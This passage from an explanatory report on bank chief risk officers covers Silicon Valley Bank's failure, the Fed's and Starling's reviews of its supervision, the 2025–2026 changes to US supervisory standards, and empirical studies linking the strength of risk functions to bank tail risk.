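- the management-level risk committees could only advise, while committees run by the business lines made most of the decisions;
- the bank's rules did not specify who should review and approve a plan to repair a breach of the risk appetite statement;
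- internal audit had left the risk function out of its plans for 2020 and 2021, despite signs of weakness.

The supervisors concluded that the risk function "either lacks or has not effectively used its authority and stature", but did not decide which. Izurieta may have been too inexperienced for a bank of this size, as both the supervisors and the bank came to believe, or she may have had too little support to succeed. Other executives also had little reason to listen to her, because their bonuses depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns and took no account of risk.

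Two of the worst decisions of 2022 also began before the post was empty. The bank was discussing longer assumed lives for its deposits in January, and it started removing hedges in March. But by then Izurieta's colleagues may have known that she was leaving, and an officer who is known to be leaving has very little influence. The bank may therefore have effectively lacked a chief risk officer for closer to ten months than eight.

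The vacancy matters more for the decisions after April. In July the bank removed its remaining hedges because it expected rates to fall. At the end of August its liquidity stress test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion. In October the bank changed two assumptions in the test, which reduced the estimated cash it needed to survive 30 days by about $13 billion. A bank with a strong CRO might have made the same choices, but it would have found it harder to make them without a serious argument.

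### What a strong CRO could have changed in 2022

A strong CRO starting in April 2022 could have blocked the new deposit assumption, or at least shown the directors the breach with and without it. The evidence for the assumption was poor because most of the deposits were recent, so the bank had little history from which to predict their behaviour.

Keeping the hedges would have helped less than many accounts suggest. They covered part of the bank's available-for-sale securities, which accounted for only $2.5 billion of the unrealised losses at the end of 2022. But the loss that alarmed depositors when the bank announced it in March 2023 came from selling those securities. Keeping the hedges might have made the announcement less frightening without reducing the much larger loss on the held-to-maturity securities.

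The CRO could also have pressed the bank to raise capital or sell securities early. At the end of 2021, SVB's securities were worth only about $1.6 billion less than it had paid for them, and its share price had peaked that November. Selling a large part of the portfolio in early 2022 would have meant taking a loss and giving up income. By the end of 2022, the loss on the securities was more than ten times as large. SVB tried to raise $2.25 billion of capital in March 2023, which was far too little to cover it.

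A CRO with enough influence could also have prepared the bank to borrow in an emergency. SVB did not test its access to the Fed's emergency lending in 2022, and it could not move its securities quickly enough to use them as collateral. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning. SVB's securities had a book value of roughly $117 billion and a lower market value. The Fed judged that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its closure more orderly.

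The best chance to save SVB was therefore in the first half of 2022, when a strong CRO might have managed it if the directors had been willing to accept a painful loss on the CRO's advice. Olson arrived less than three months before the failure and had almost no time to save the bank.

### The supervisors' part

Supervisors rated SVB's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, even while they criticised its risk management. They gave its liquidity the top score until 2022. Because the bank was profitable and its weaknesses had not yet produced losses, examiners treated the problems as tolerable. The hours they planned to spend on the bank also fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, even as it grew.

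A larger Fed team took over in 2021 and soon found more problems. It issued six findings on liquidity that November and three urgent ones on governance the following May, then downgraded the bank in August 2022. The Fed had let staff put off the new rating by six months because they thought it would look odd to downgrade a bank so soon after others had rated it satisfactory. After the downgrade, staff spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum of understanding, which was still unfinished when the bank failed.

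The new team also gave governance and liquidity priority over interest rates, and postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023. Its examination of governance contributed to Izurieta's departure while rates were rising rapidly, and supervisors then did not insist on an acting CRO. Asking for a more experienced officer was reasonable, but it did not address the securities the bank already held.

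The Fed had other warnings about SVB. The bank failed the Fed's regular computer screens for weak earnings from early 2022 and for weak liquidity from late 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. In mid-February 2023, a staff presentation to the Fed's Board named SVB as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks". The Federal Reserve OIG concluded that examiners should have looked closely at how rising interest rates were affecting the bank's securities.

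### Two official explanations

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the first review of the failure, which the Federal Reserve (2023) published seven weeks later. The review listed the bank's directors and managers as the first cause, followed by supervisors who missed some risks and acted too slowly on others. It also blamed looser rules after 2018 and a softer approach to supervision.

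The review found some evidence for this last point. The Fed had raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed it at SVB by at least three years. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and would have had to act. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising them. But the review found no formal policy behind this pressure and described its effect on SVB as difficult to judge. It also acknowledged that SVB might have stayed below the size thresholds to avoid the stricter rules.

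Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, had long wanted an outside review. She announced its first findings in London on 18 September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) quotes her as saying that staff "knew, or should have known, about these vulnerabilities as early as March 2022". In October she said staff had known of the interest-rate and liquidity risks for at least nine months before the failure, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (EconoTimes, 2026).

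The reviewers, from the consulting firm Starling, blamed a long-standing fear of acting wrongly and confusion over who could make decisions. They rejected the idea that the 2018 changes had delayed supervisors. They also cleared Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, who had stepped down in October 2021. Bowman said SVB received 54 supervisory findings between 2019 and its failure, and that none required it to fix its core financial risks.

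The number supports her complaint that supervisors spend too much effort on processes. Even in their 2021 findings on liquidity, supervisors mostly asked for better tests, limits and plans. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) had already compared this style of examination to management consulting.

The two reviews agree more than the political dispute would suggest. Both describe examiners who saw serious weaknesses but waited for certainty and were unsure who could decide. They disagree about where that caution came from, and Quarles's departure does not settle the question because staff can keep habits learned under a previous boss. Starling's finding concerns delays by supervisors, so it does not bear on Barr's separate argument that stricter liquidity rules would have forced the bank itself to act.

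Both vice chairs had an interest in the result. Barr had led supervision since July 2022, and his reviewers were Fed staff. Bowman voted for the 2019 rule that loosened standards for banks of SVB's size, and she is now restructuring supervision, partly based on the new findings. The Fed had not released Starling's full report when Bowman announced the findings. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, described the preliminary document as an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

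Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". In a July letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had asked the Fed's inspector general whether the review was a waste of government money. The American Prospect (2026) noted that Starling's advisers include Gary Cohn, an economic adviser in the first Trump administration, and Lara Warner, Credit Suisse's chief risk and compliance officer at the time of the Archegos loss. These connections do not make the findings wrong, but outsiders need the full report to check them properly.

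The Fed now requires examination teams to report monthly to the heads of supervision on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. If that rule had existed in 2022, SVB's vacant chief risk officer post would have been an obvious item to report.

### Action against the executives

The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion. In January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as the bank's receiver, sued 17 of its former officers and directors for negligence and breach of duty. The complaint concerned the bank's purchase of long-dated securities, its removal of the hedges and a dividend of about $294 million paid to its parent in December 2022.

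The Fed can fine bankers for unsafe practices, but Warren and Representative Maxine Waters complained in March 2026 that it had still not used its powers against SVB's executives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bowman Queried Over SVB Executives Probe by Sen. Warren* (2026).

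## Why the officer's independence depends on outside supervision

When directors want to take a risk, a CRO has few allies other than supervisors. The bank pays the CRO's salary, and the directors who can protect the CRO answer to the shareholders. Ineffective supervision can therefore leave the CRO with little support. Supervisors criticised the weak authority of Silicon Valley Bank's risk function in April 2020 and again in May 2022, but this did little to strengthen it before the bank failed in March 2023.

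Often this is enough. Shareholders lose money when a bank misjudges a client, as Credit Suisse did with Archegos, so they should want a CRO who can stop it. But shareholders can also gain from a risk that does more harm than good. Suppose the hypothetical national bank with $7 billion of capital considers a strategy with a 90% chance of earning an extra $1 billion and a 10% chance of losing $15 billion. On average the strategy loses $600 million. But the shareholders can't lose more than their $7 billion, so on average they gain $200 million. Depositors and the deposit insurance fund would bear the other $8 billion of the loss, which costs them $800 million on average.

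A CRO would be right to oppose this strategy, but the directors would be serving their shareholders by overruling the objection. Direct access to the board would not help, because the directors already understand the risk. Nor would a rule that only the board may dismiss the CRO, and the directors could raise any written limit that blocked the strategy. The CRO would need support from someone outside the bank who represents the people exposed to the $8 billion loss.

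More capital could partly replace outside backing for the CRO. With $15 billion of capital, the shareholders would bear the whole loss, so they would have good reason to side with the CRO. The case for outside backing is therefore strongest at banks with little capital.

### What a supervisor can add

Examiners can demand records that shareholders never see, and at SVB they learned that the risk committee never met the CRO alone. They can also talk to the CRO in private. A chief executive who expects them to do so has less to gain from keeping a dispute out of the board's papers. But the CRO may still hold back if the examiners' next letter would make it obvious who had talked.

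Supervisors also see inside competing banks. A CRO who thinks the bank's deposit assumption is too optimistic can argue mainly from the bank's own history, while examiners may know that nine similar banks all use more cautious assumptions. Examiners learn this partly from horizontal reviews, in which they study the same subject at several banks.

A chief risk officer (CRO) would have little independence without the threat of a supervisory finding, a lower rating or enforcement action. Even before examiners act, the CRO can warn the chief executive that they will probably object to a loan. The chief executive can then give way without admitting that the CRO was right about it.

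### The case that supervisors weaken risk management

Critics reply that supervisors can weaken a risk department by keeping it busy. For each finding, someone has to write a repair plan, change the policy, collect proof that staff follow it and report progress to the directors. Much of that work falls to the CRO's staff. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* reports that the eight largest American banking groups had 121 open Fed findings at the end of 2025, or about 15 each. The 16 other domestic groups with at least $100 billion in assets had 162, or about ten each.

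The Fed can also be slow to confirm that a bank has fixed a problem. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) reports that, for most of the findings it examined from horizontal reviews, staff took several months to confirm the fix after the bank submitted its evidence.

Bowman (2026) testified in June that many past findings had concerned procedures or documents and did not point to a threat to the bank, while others had applied the largest banks' best practices to very different institutions. She argued that such findings diverted bankers and examiners from material financial risks. A commenter on the new rule from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) similarly complained that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands (Federal Register, 2026).

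Supervision might also make directors less watchful if they assume that examiners will catch whatever they miss. *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, by Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, cites conflicting research on this. Li and Song (2013) found across countries that supervision eroded the independence of bank boards, while Becher and Frye (2011) concluded that regulated banks had stronger internal monitoring than unregulated ones.

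The complaint about paperwork is convincing, but only as a criticism of what examiners ask for. They could ask for less and still support a CRO on the few risks that might make the bank fail, but it is hard to know early enough which risks those are. For example, a missing procedure for handling limit breaches does a bank no harm until a serious breach occurs.

### What happens when supervision gets closer or lighter

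Because the Fed divides the country into 12 districts, it is possible to test whether banks are safer when supervisors give them more attention. A mid-sized bank may be among the largest in its district and so receive more attention than a similar bank in a district with several bigger ones.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used records of how supervisors spend their time to show that the top-ranked banks in a district get more attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk. Compared with a matched sample of other banks, the top-ranked banks held less risky loans, were less volatile and suffered less in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. In a summary of an earlier version, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) reported that the top-ranked banks' stock returns were lower, in line with the reduction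 in risk, so shareholders may have given up some return for the extra safety.

In 1983 a regional office that supervised American savings and loan institutions moved to Texas, which reduced supervision of some of them. According to Chronopoulos and colleagues, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that the less supervised institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and held less capital.

Both studies measure supervisory attention as a whole, so they can't show whether examiners made banks safer by backing risk officers or by correcting problems themselves.

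#### The 2018 law

Chronopoulos and colleagues studied the effect of lighter regulation after the 2018 law raised the size threshold for stricter standards. They followed 91 bank holding companies from the start of 2015 to the first quarter of 2020. The 20 with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets stood to benefit from the law, and the other 71, with $10 billion to $50 billion, served as a comparison group.

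The researchers used difference-in-differences. For example, if risk had grown by 2% a quarter in both groups before the law, and afterwards by 4% at the larger banks and 2% at the smaller ones, they would attribute the extra two percentage points to the law. This assumes that risk would otherwise have kept growing at the same rate in both groups. The researchers found no significant difference in the groups' trends before the law, which makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

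The main measure was the growth of risk-weighted assets, which count riskier assets more heavily. After the law, these grew about two percentage points a quarter faster at the relieved banks than the comparison group's record would predict. The difference equals 79% of the average quarterly growth in the whole sample.

Risk-weighted assets also rise when a bank makes more ordinary loans, so the researchers also used other measures of risk. The relieved banks' capital fell relative to their risk-weighted assets, and their estimated distance from insolvency shrank. The evidence from bad loans was weaker. Payments between 30 and 89 days late rose only marginally, and the increase in those at least 90 days late was not statistically significant. The data end before the pandemic, too early to show whether the extra risk led to large losses.

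The study does not measure what happens when banks no longer need a CRO. Chronopoulos and colleagues list the CRO requirement among the burdens the law lifted, but the Fed's 2019 rule kept it for every holding company with at least $50 billion in assets, so none of the 20 banks got lasting relief from it. The law did open the way to looser requirements on stress tests, capital planning and liquidity, and the study cannot separate their effects.

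If anything, the result suggests that a compulsory CRO could not hold risk down once other outside pressure eased. But risk rose less at banks with better governance scores, which were available for 74 of the 91 companies. Internal checks may therefore limit risk to some extent on their own. The scores cover matters such as board structure, executive pay and takeover defences, so they provide little information about the risk department in particular.

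The banks given relief also became more profitable and spent less on compliance. This seems to conflict with the finding by Hirtle and colleagues that closer supervision did not reduce profits. Detailed rules may cost more than extra visits from examiners, which could explain part of the difference. Some of the higher profit may also have been the usual return for taking more risk, which would look less attractive after a recession.

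### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

Since October 2025 the Fed has changed what its examiners look for and how readily they can object.

| | Earlier practice | New practice |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Many concerned procedures and documents | Must involve a likely and significant financial harm, harm already done, or a breach of law |
| Checking repairs | Examiners often repeated the bank's own checks | Examiners rely on internal audit if it is effective |
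| Horizontal reviews of large banks outside the top eight | Nearly all such banks, with the same scope | Smaller groups, and only if the benefits outweigh the costs |
| "Well managed" status at large banks | Lost after a deficient rating for capital, liquidity or governance | Can survive one slightly deficient rating |
| Supervision staff at the Fed's Board | Nearly 500 authorised posts | About 350 planned by the end of 2026 |

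The new approach began when Aiken and Williams (2025), in the staff memo *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to let processes and documentation distract them. They also promised a new standard for findings, which Guynn and Williams (2026) set out the following April in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. Unless a bank has already suffered significant harm, a finding about its safety now requires "a significant probability of significant harm" to its financial condition. An enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of abnormal harm, where "abnormal" means substantially more than significant. The vice chair for supervision can grant exceptions.

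For lesser problems, examiners can make an observation, which the bank may ignore. In February 2026, the Fed also began applying the new standard to old findings, closing some and downgrading others to observations.

The Fed did not join the OCC and the FDIC in adopting the rule on findings in August, but it had already set comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”*, 2026).

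#### How the new test would work

Under this test, an examiner would find it hard to criticise the hypothetical bank that holds $4.3 billion of office loans against a limit of $4 billion. The extra $300 million would add about $45 million to the bank's losses in a severe recession, and the bank can afford to lose $2 billion. The examiner could still record an observation, but the CRO could no longer warn the chief executive that a binding finding was likely, even if nobody had dealt with the breach for six months.

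SVB would have met the test by the end of 2022. Guynn and Williams count a loss as significant harm if it leaves a bank less than well capitalised with its assets valued at market prices, and SVB's unrecognised losses had by then consumed nearly all its equity. Examiners could have acted earlier if they had plausible evidence of what a rise in interest rates would do. The May 2022 findings about the CRO's weak position would have been much harder to justify, because nobody could easily estimate how much the bank would lose if its risk committee never met the CRO alone.

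Another instruction bars examiners from requiring a bank to place assets with the Fed in advance as a condition of borrowing from it later. SVB was badly prepared for such emergency borrowing. Bowman wants to encourage preparation by having the liquidity rules recognise collateral placed in advance. That might work, but a CRO trying to persuade the bank to prepare would have to cite the incentive rather than an examiner's demand.

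#### The case for the changes

When the Federal Reserve (2025) published the first memo that November, Bowman said the approach was "not about narrowing our focus—it is about sharpening it". Rugaber and Sweet (2025), in *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines on supervision*, reported that banks welcomed it. *Bank Supervision*, an analysis by the think tank American Action Forum, argues that the OCC and FDIC rule should reduce examiner overreach and compliance costs, although its success will depend on how the agencies carry it out.

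Some of the changes could help a CRO directly. If a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, the Fed will normally record an observation instead of a finding. Risk officers can therefore tell their chief executive that the bank will fare best if it admits a problem early. Examiners must also describe each weakness in plain language and say what would count as a satisfactory repair, which should reduce expensive guesswork.

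The reorganisation might also speed up decisions. Berry reported in October that Bowman plans to divide supervision into five regions, each under a single leader. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), she intends this to match authority with accountability, after an outside review of SVB blamed the division of responsibility between the Fed's Board and its regional banks. A CRO whose bank is getting into trouble would benefit if examiners knew who could make decisions.

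#### The case against them

Some commenters told the OCC and the FDIC that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied in the Federal Register that this did not match their experience. Other commenters feared that banks would improve their results at the expense of controls, and the agencies replied that they expected banks to operate prudently. That reply is unconvincing, since supervision exists partly because banks do not always operate prudently.

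The change in ratings may matter more to CROs than the change in findings. A large bank's governance rating covers its risk controls, and a poor rating used to end its "well managed" status. A company without that status can face limits on acquisitions and new activities. A large bank can now keep the status with a slightly deficient governance rating. For other ratings, the Fed has told examiners not to give management more weight than the other components. Regulators have also proposed replacing subjective assessments of management with measurable factors in the rating system for individual banks. Whether anyone listens to a CRO is much harder to measure than whether the bank has one.

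Staff cuts could weaken the backing further. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) reports that Bowman hoped to shrink the Board's supervision division in Washington mainly through attrition, retirements and voluntary departures. The Fed also relies more on other agencies' examinations of banks owned by the holding companies it supervises. For national banks, that agency is the OCC, which has proposed exempting all but eight from its detailed risk standards.

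Examiners need some protection if they are to support a CRO against a chief executive. According to the Senate Banking Committee, Democratic senators wrote to Bowman about reports that she might have pressured examiners or removed them from their roles after bank executives complained. The letter does not establish that this happened. But Guynn and Williams encourage banks to report supervisors who depart from the new principles, and an examiner who expects such a complaint may be more reluctant to press a doubtful case.

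#### Early signs

About 80% of large banks now count as well managed, up from around 60% in 2025 and less than 40% in 2024, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. The latest increase largely reflects a new definition of "well managed" that took effect in January 2026. The earlier increase came before that change, so better management or more lenient examiners may explain it.

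The number of open findings at large banks also fell in the second half of 2025, but examiners can close a finding either because the bank fixed the weakness or because the weakness no longer qualifies as a finding. Neither figure shows whether CROs have lost staff or influence. Citigroup's recent cuts to risk and compliance jobs may be a sign that they have, though the cuts also reflect the end of a large repair programme. Other banks may well wait until examiners close their old findings before deciding how many risk officers they still need.

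## Studies that link stronger risk officers to lower risk

To test whether a stronger CRO makes a bank safer, researchers need more than ratings and counts of findings. They need to measure both the strength of the risk function and the bank's risk, at enough banks to compare them. Ellul and Yerramilli did this in a 2013 study of 72 bank holding companies, which together held 78% of American banking assets at the end of 2007.

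### Scoring the risk function

They went through each company's annual reports and shareholder filings for 1994 to 2009 and recorded six things for every year:

- whether the company had a CRO, or someone with an equivalent company-wide job;
- whether the CRO was an executive officer;
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives;
- the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay;
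- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average committee that year.

They combined these six measures into a single score, the Risk Management Index (RMI), using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the banks differ most. In practice, this gives the most weight to measures that rise and fall together, whereas a simple average would have weighted all six equally.

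Suppose there were only three measures: the CRO's rank, the CRO's pay and the number of committee meetings. If rank and pay had a correlation of 0.8 and meetings were unrelated to either, the method would give rank and pay equal weight and ignore meetings. The resulting score would capture 60% of the total variation in the three measures. The researchers don't have to choose the weights themselves, but the weights depend on which measures are correlated, not on which ones reduce risk. If only frequent meetings restrained traders, the score would not reflect this.

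The pay data are also incomplete, because American companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was one of them in only about a fifth of cases. For other CROs, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below the fifth-best-paid executive's pay. Where a company had no CRO, they generally used the chief financial officer's pay. They argue that this overstates the standing of weak CROs and so makes a link with risk harder to find. That is probably right, and the results became stronger when they instead used zero for banks without a CRO.

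None of the six measures covers whether the CRO can refuse a loan or who can dismiss the CRO. Wells Fargo, whose growth the Fed later capped, had the highest average score for 2005 and 2006, at 1.27. A bank may have strong checks on its lending but weak ones on its sales staff, and the index does not measure the two separately.

### Measuring tail risk

The study measures a bank's tail risk as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days.

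Suppose that on its twelve worst days a bank's shares fell by 9.1%, 7.4%, 6.2%, 5.5%, 4.9%, 4.6%, 4.3%, 4.0%, 3.8%, 3.6%, 3.4% and 3.2%. The average fall is 5.0%, so the bank's tail risk is 0.050. Adding a thirteenth day with a fall of 3.1% lowers the average to about 4.9%. Tail risk averaged 0.047 across all the banks and years in the study.

Tail risk depends only on the size of the worst losses. If the worst fall had been 21.1% instead of 9.1%, tail risk over twelve days would have been 6.0%, but value-at-risk would not have changed.

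Share prices reflect what investors know and fear, which may differ from the risks the bank holds. A bank that insures others against a crash can have a steady share price for years, so the measure is most informative during a crash.

### Lower losses at higher-scoring banks

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank's tail risk in 2007 and 2008 with its average score in the two years before, adjusting for size, profits, capital, bad loans and the mix of loans and deposits. Banks that scored one point higher had an average fall on their worst days that was 2.9 percentage points smaller.

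Most banks' scores differ by less than a point. JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 before the crisis and Citigroup 0.48, and a gap of that size corresponds to about two percentage points. A score one standard deviation higher, a typical distance from the average bank, was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. Higher-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and better share returns, with the annual return about 3.3 percentage points higher for every extra 0.1 on the index.

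It is less clear how these banks avoided losses. They first appeared to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, those not backed by a government-sponsored agency. But the very largest banks held a disproportionate share of these securities, and after the researchers accounted for that, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't establish that strong risk officers foresaw the subprime crisis.

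The link was weaker over the whole period from 1995 to 2010. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. For an average bank with a market value of $10 billion, that means losing about $445 million instead of $470 million on one of its worst days.

Without adjustments, the score has almost no relationship with tail risk. Big banks tend to have both higher scores and higher tail risk, which hides any difference between banks of similar size. Adjusting for size is therefore sensible, but the result depends on how well it is done.

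Higher-scoring banks also had a higher return on assets, and the gap was wider during the crisis. Their shares did better only in the crisis years, so a chief executive would have seen no share price reward for strengthening the risk function in ordinary years.

The index also measured more than the strength of risk officers. When Ellul and Yerramilli examined its components separately, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee. The CRO's relative pay was more closely associated with profits during the crisis, and with tail risk in comparisons between banks over the longer period.

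### Cautious banks choose strong officers

The Fed did not require a CRO until 2015, so the banks in the study had largely chosen how much power to give theirs. A bank whose board dislikes risk may make safer loans and also hire a respected CRO. The CRO would then look effective even if the bank would have made the same loans without one.

Suppose 50 cautious banks have tail risk of 4%, 50 bold ones have tail risk of 6%, and CROs have no effect on either group. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have a strong CRO, average tail risk is 4.4% at banks with strong CROs and 5.6% at the rest. A researcher who couldn't observe how cautious each bank was would credit strong CROs with reducing tail risk by 1.2 percentage points.

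Conversely, banks that plan to take more risk might hire stronger risk officers to manage it, which would make CROs look less useful than they are. There is some sign of this too, since banks with less capital had higher scores, as did those whose chief executives gained more from a volatile share price.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried several ways to separate the effect of a strong risk function from the effects of other traits of the banks that choose one. Each coefficient in the table is the change in tail risk associated with a one-point higher score, so −0.022 means tail risk is 2.2 percentage points lower. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the estimate. As a rough guide, an estimate at least twice the size of its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

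| Comparison | Coefficient | Standard error | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between banks, 2007 and 2008 | −0.029 | 0.010 | 1% level |
| Between banks, 1995 to 2010 | −0.009 | 0.004 | 5% level |
| Each bank with itself | −0.022 | 0.010 | 5% level |
| Each bank with itself, constant index weights | −0.011 | 0.007 | Not significant |
| Each bank with itself, seven-part index | −0.010 | 0.007 | Not significant |
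| Instrumental variables, 2007 and 2008 | −0.049 | 0.027 | 10% level |
| Instrumental variables, 2001 to 2010 | −0.021 | 0.012 | 10% level |
| Dynamic panel | −0.097 | 0.014 | 1% level |

#### Comparing each bank with itself

Fixed effects control for everything about a bank that stays the same, such as a long-standing culture of caution, so each bank is compared with itself over time. Banks had lower tail risk after years in which their own scores were unusually high. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with 13% lower tail risk, a larger difference than in the comparison between banks.

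This method can't remove the effect of changes in a bank's attitude to risk. A new chief executive might cut risky lending and promote the CRO in the same year. The study adjusts for whether the chief executive changed, but not for the new one's attitude to risk.

The estimate also relies on only about 5% of the variation in scores, because fixed differences between banks, common yearly changes and a few other characteristics explain the rest. Part of that 5% may come from the index itself. The researchers recalculated its weights every year, so a bank could move up or down relative to others without changing anything.

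Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Internet Appendix for “Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk”*, repeated the comparison with constant index weights, and again with a seventh component that recorded whether the main management risk committee reported to the board. Both times the estimate fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Their article calls the results with these alternative indexes qualitatively similar, which is fair for the comparisons between banks but overstates the similarity for this one. With constant weights, the reduction in tail risk would be closer to 7% than 13%, and the data would also be consistent with no effect.

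#### The Russian crisis of 1998

Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, and bank shares fell sharply. If banks match their risk controls to the dangers they face, the banks hit hardest should have strengthened their controls the most.

Risk management scores rose across the industry after 1999, but no faster at the banks with above-average losses in 1998. Those banks had lower scores than similar banks over the next decade. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that banks have fairly rigid business models. They cite Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), who found that the institutions that did worst in 1998 were also among the worst performers in 2007 and 2008.

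This supports the idea that some banks are cautious and others are not. It also makes the fixed-effects comparison more useful, because fixed effects remove the influence of a culture that never changes. But the test of how banks responded immediately after the crisis covers only 37 banks, so it could easily have missed a modest response.

#### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is something that changes a bank's score but has no other effect on its risk. Ellul and Yerramilli's instrument was the average rise in scores between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. A bank whose peers were all strengthening their risk functions would probably be under some pressure to follow, whatever its own attitude to risk. They then used only the part of each bank's later score that this average predicted.

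The estimated effects are in the same direction but imprecise. For the crisis years, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about ten percentage points for each one-point increase in the index to a very small increase.

The test makes it less likely that the whole result comes from banks that became cautious just before the crisis. It does not rule out changes that affected all banks of a similar size. For example, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 made it easier for banks to combine with securities firms and insurers. If the law affected large banks more, it could have changed both their scores in 2000 and their risk years later. The method also divides the banks into only ten size groups, so one unusual group could strongly affect the result.

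#### Dynamic panel estimates

After a terrible year, a bank may cut its risks and promote its CRO at the same time. The dynamic panel method deals with this by controlling for tail risk in the previous two years and using the bank's older data as instruments.

The result is too large to believe. It implies that a score one standard deviation higher reduces tail risk by 2.7 percentage points, more than half the average. The model passed a standard test of its instruments with a p-value of 1.000, but a value that high often means the model has too many instruments for the test to detect a problem.

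Ellul and Yerramilli believe that both explanations matter in practice and are very difficult to separate. They claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole link. A stronger risk function probably reduced tail risk, but the less favourable estimates suggest the effect was modest.

### Who the officer reports to

The index does not record whether the CRO reports to the board or to the chief executive. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) takes this information from American banks' 2006 filings and compares it with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

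The study had basic data on 372 banks, of which 49 had a CRO on the executive board. Having a CRO on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. The study had data on reporting lines for only 85 banks, mostly larger ones. The CRO reported directly to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six.

Shares in the 85 banks lost 26% on average. After adjustments, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks where the CRO reported to the board, and 28 points lower where the CRO reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement.

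These large differences come from thirteen banks, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of either result. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid instruments, so they could not rule out that better-run banks chose to have the CRO report to the board. They also measured returns and profits, not risk, and did not separately test the double reporting line that the Fed later required.

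Their results on committees are more useful to a bank deciding what to do. Having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting in 2006 was associated with returns about five points higher. A bank with a committee therefore did as well as a bank without one only if the committee met six or seven times a year, and the average was about four. Meetings can also be a sign of trouble, as they were at Silicon Valley Bank in 2022.

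Both studies suggest that an active board committee matters more than the CRO's place among the executives. They are less consistent on directors' experience. Ellul and Yerramilli count having a director with a finance background on the risk committee as a strength. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more such directors on the whole board did worse in the crisis, although the result was not significant in most of their smaller samples. Directors who know banking may be both better at spotting risks and more comfortable taking them.

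Aebi and colleagues warn that a powerful CRO could also cost shareholders money in good times, but Ellul and Yerramilli's data, which cover a longer period, show little sign of this.

### Risk departments and subprime loans

A lender that plans to sell a mortgage to investors has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay, because the investors will bear the loss. In *Financial regulation and securitization*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) studied this problem in subprime lending, using differences in how easily lenders could sell their loans. They found that stronger risk management departments partly offset the problem.

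This finding concerns the quality of the loans themselves, which is closer than share prices to what a risk department does. But it may not be about CROs, because Ellul and Yerramilli describe the measure of strength in two different ways. In one place, it is the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives, and lenders where this share was larger had fewer defaults. In another, it is the chief financial officer's power. If the second description is correct, the study links powerful chief financial officers to better loans, which is weaker evidence for giving power to a separate risk officer.

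Keys and colleagues also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. They suggested that lightly regulated lenders had more to lose from careless lending because their finances were more fragile. They warned against stricter rules that fail to align lenders' incentives with those of the investors who buy the loans.

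## Studies that find no effect, or more risk

Most of the banks that Ellul and Yerramilli studied had chosen how much power to give a CRO. The Dodd-Frank Act gave researchers a better test, because it forced some banks to add a board risk committee or a CRO. Those banks did not become measurably safer as a result. Another study, mostly of the years before the crisis, found that banks with CROs held more of the riskiest derivatives.

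### Banks that had no choice

The main evidence on the mandate comes from *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024). When Congress passed the act in July 2010, some large banks lacked a committee or a CRO and had to add one by 2015, while others already had one. If the new committees and officers reduced risk, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had to add them.

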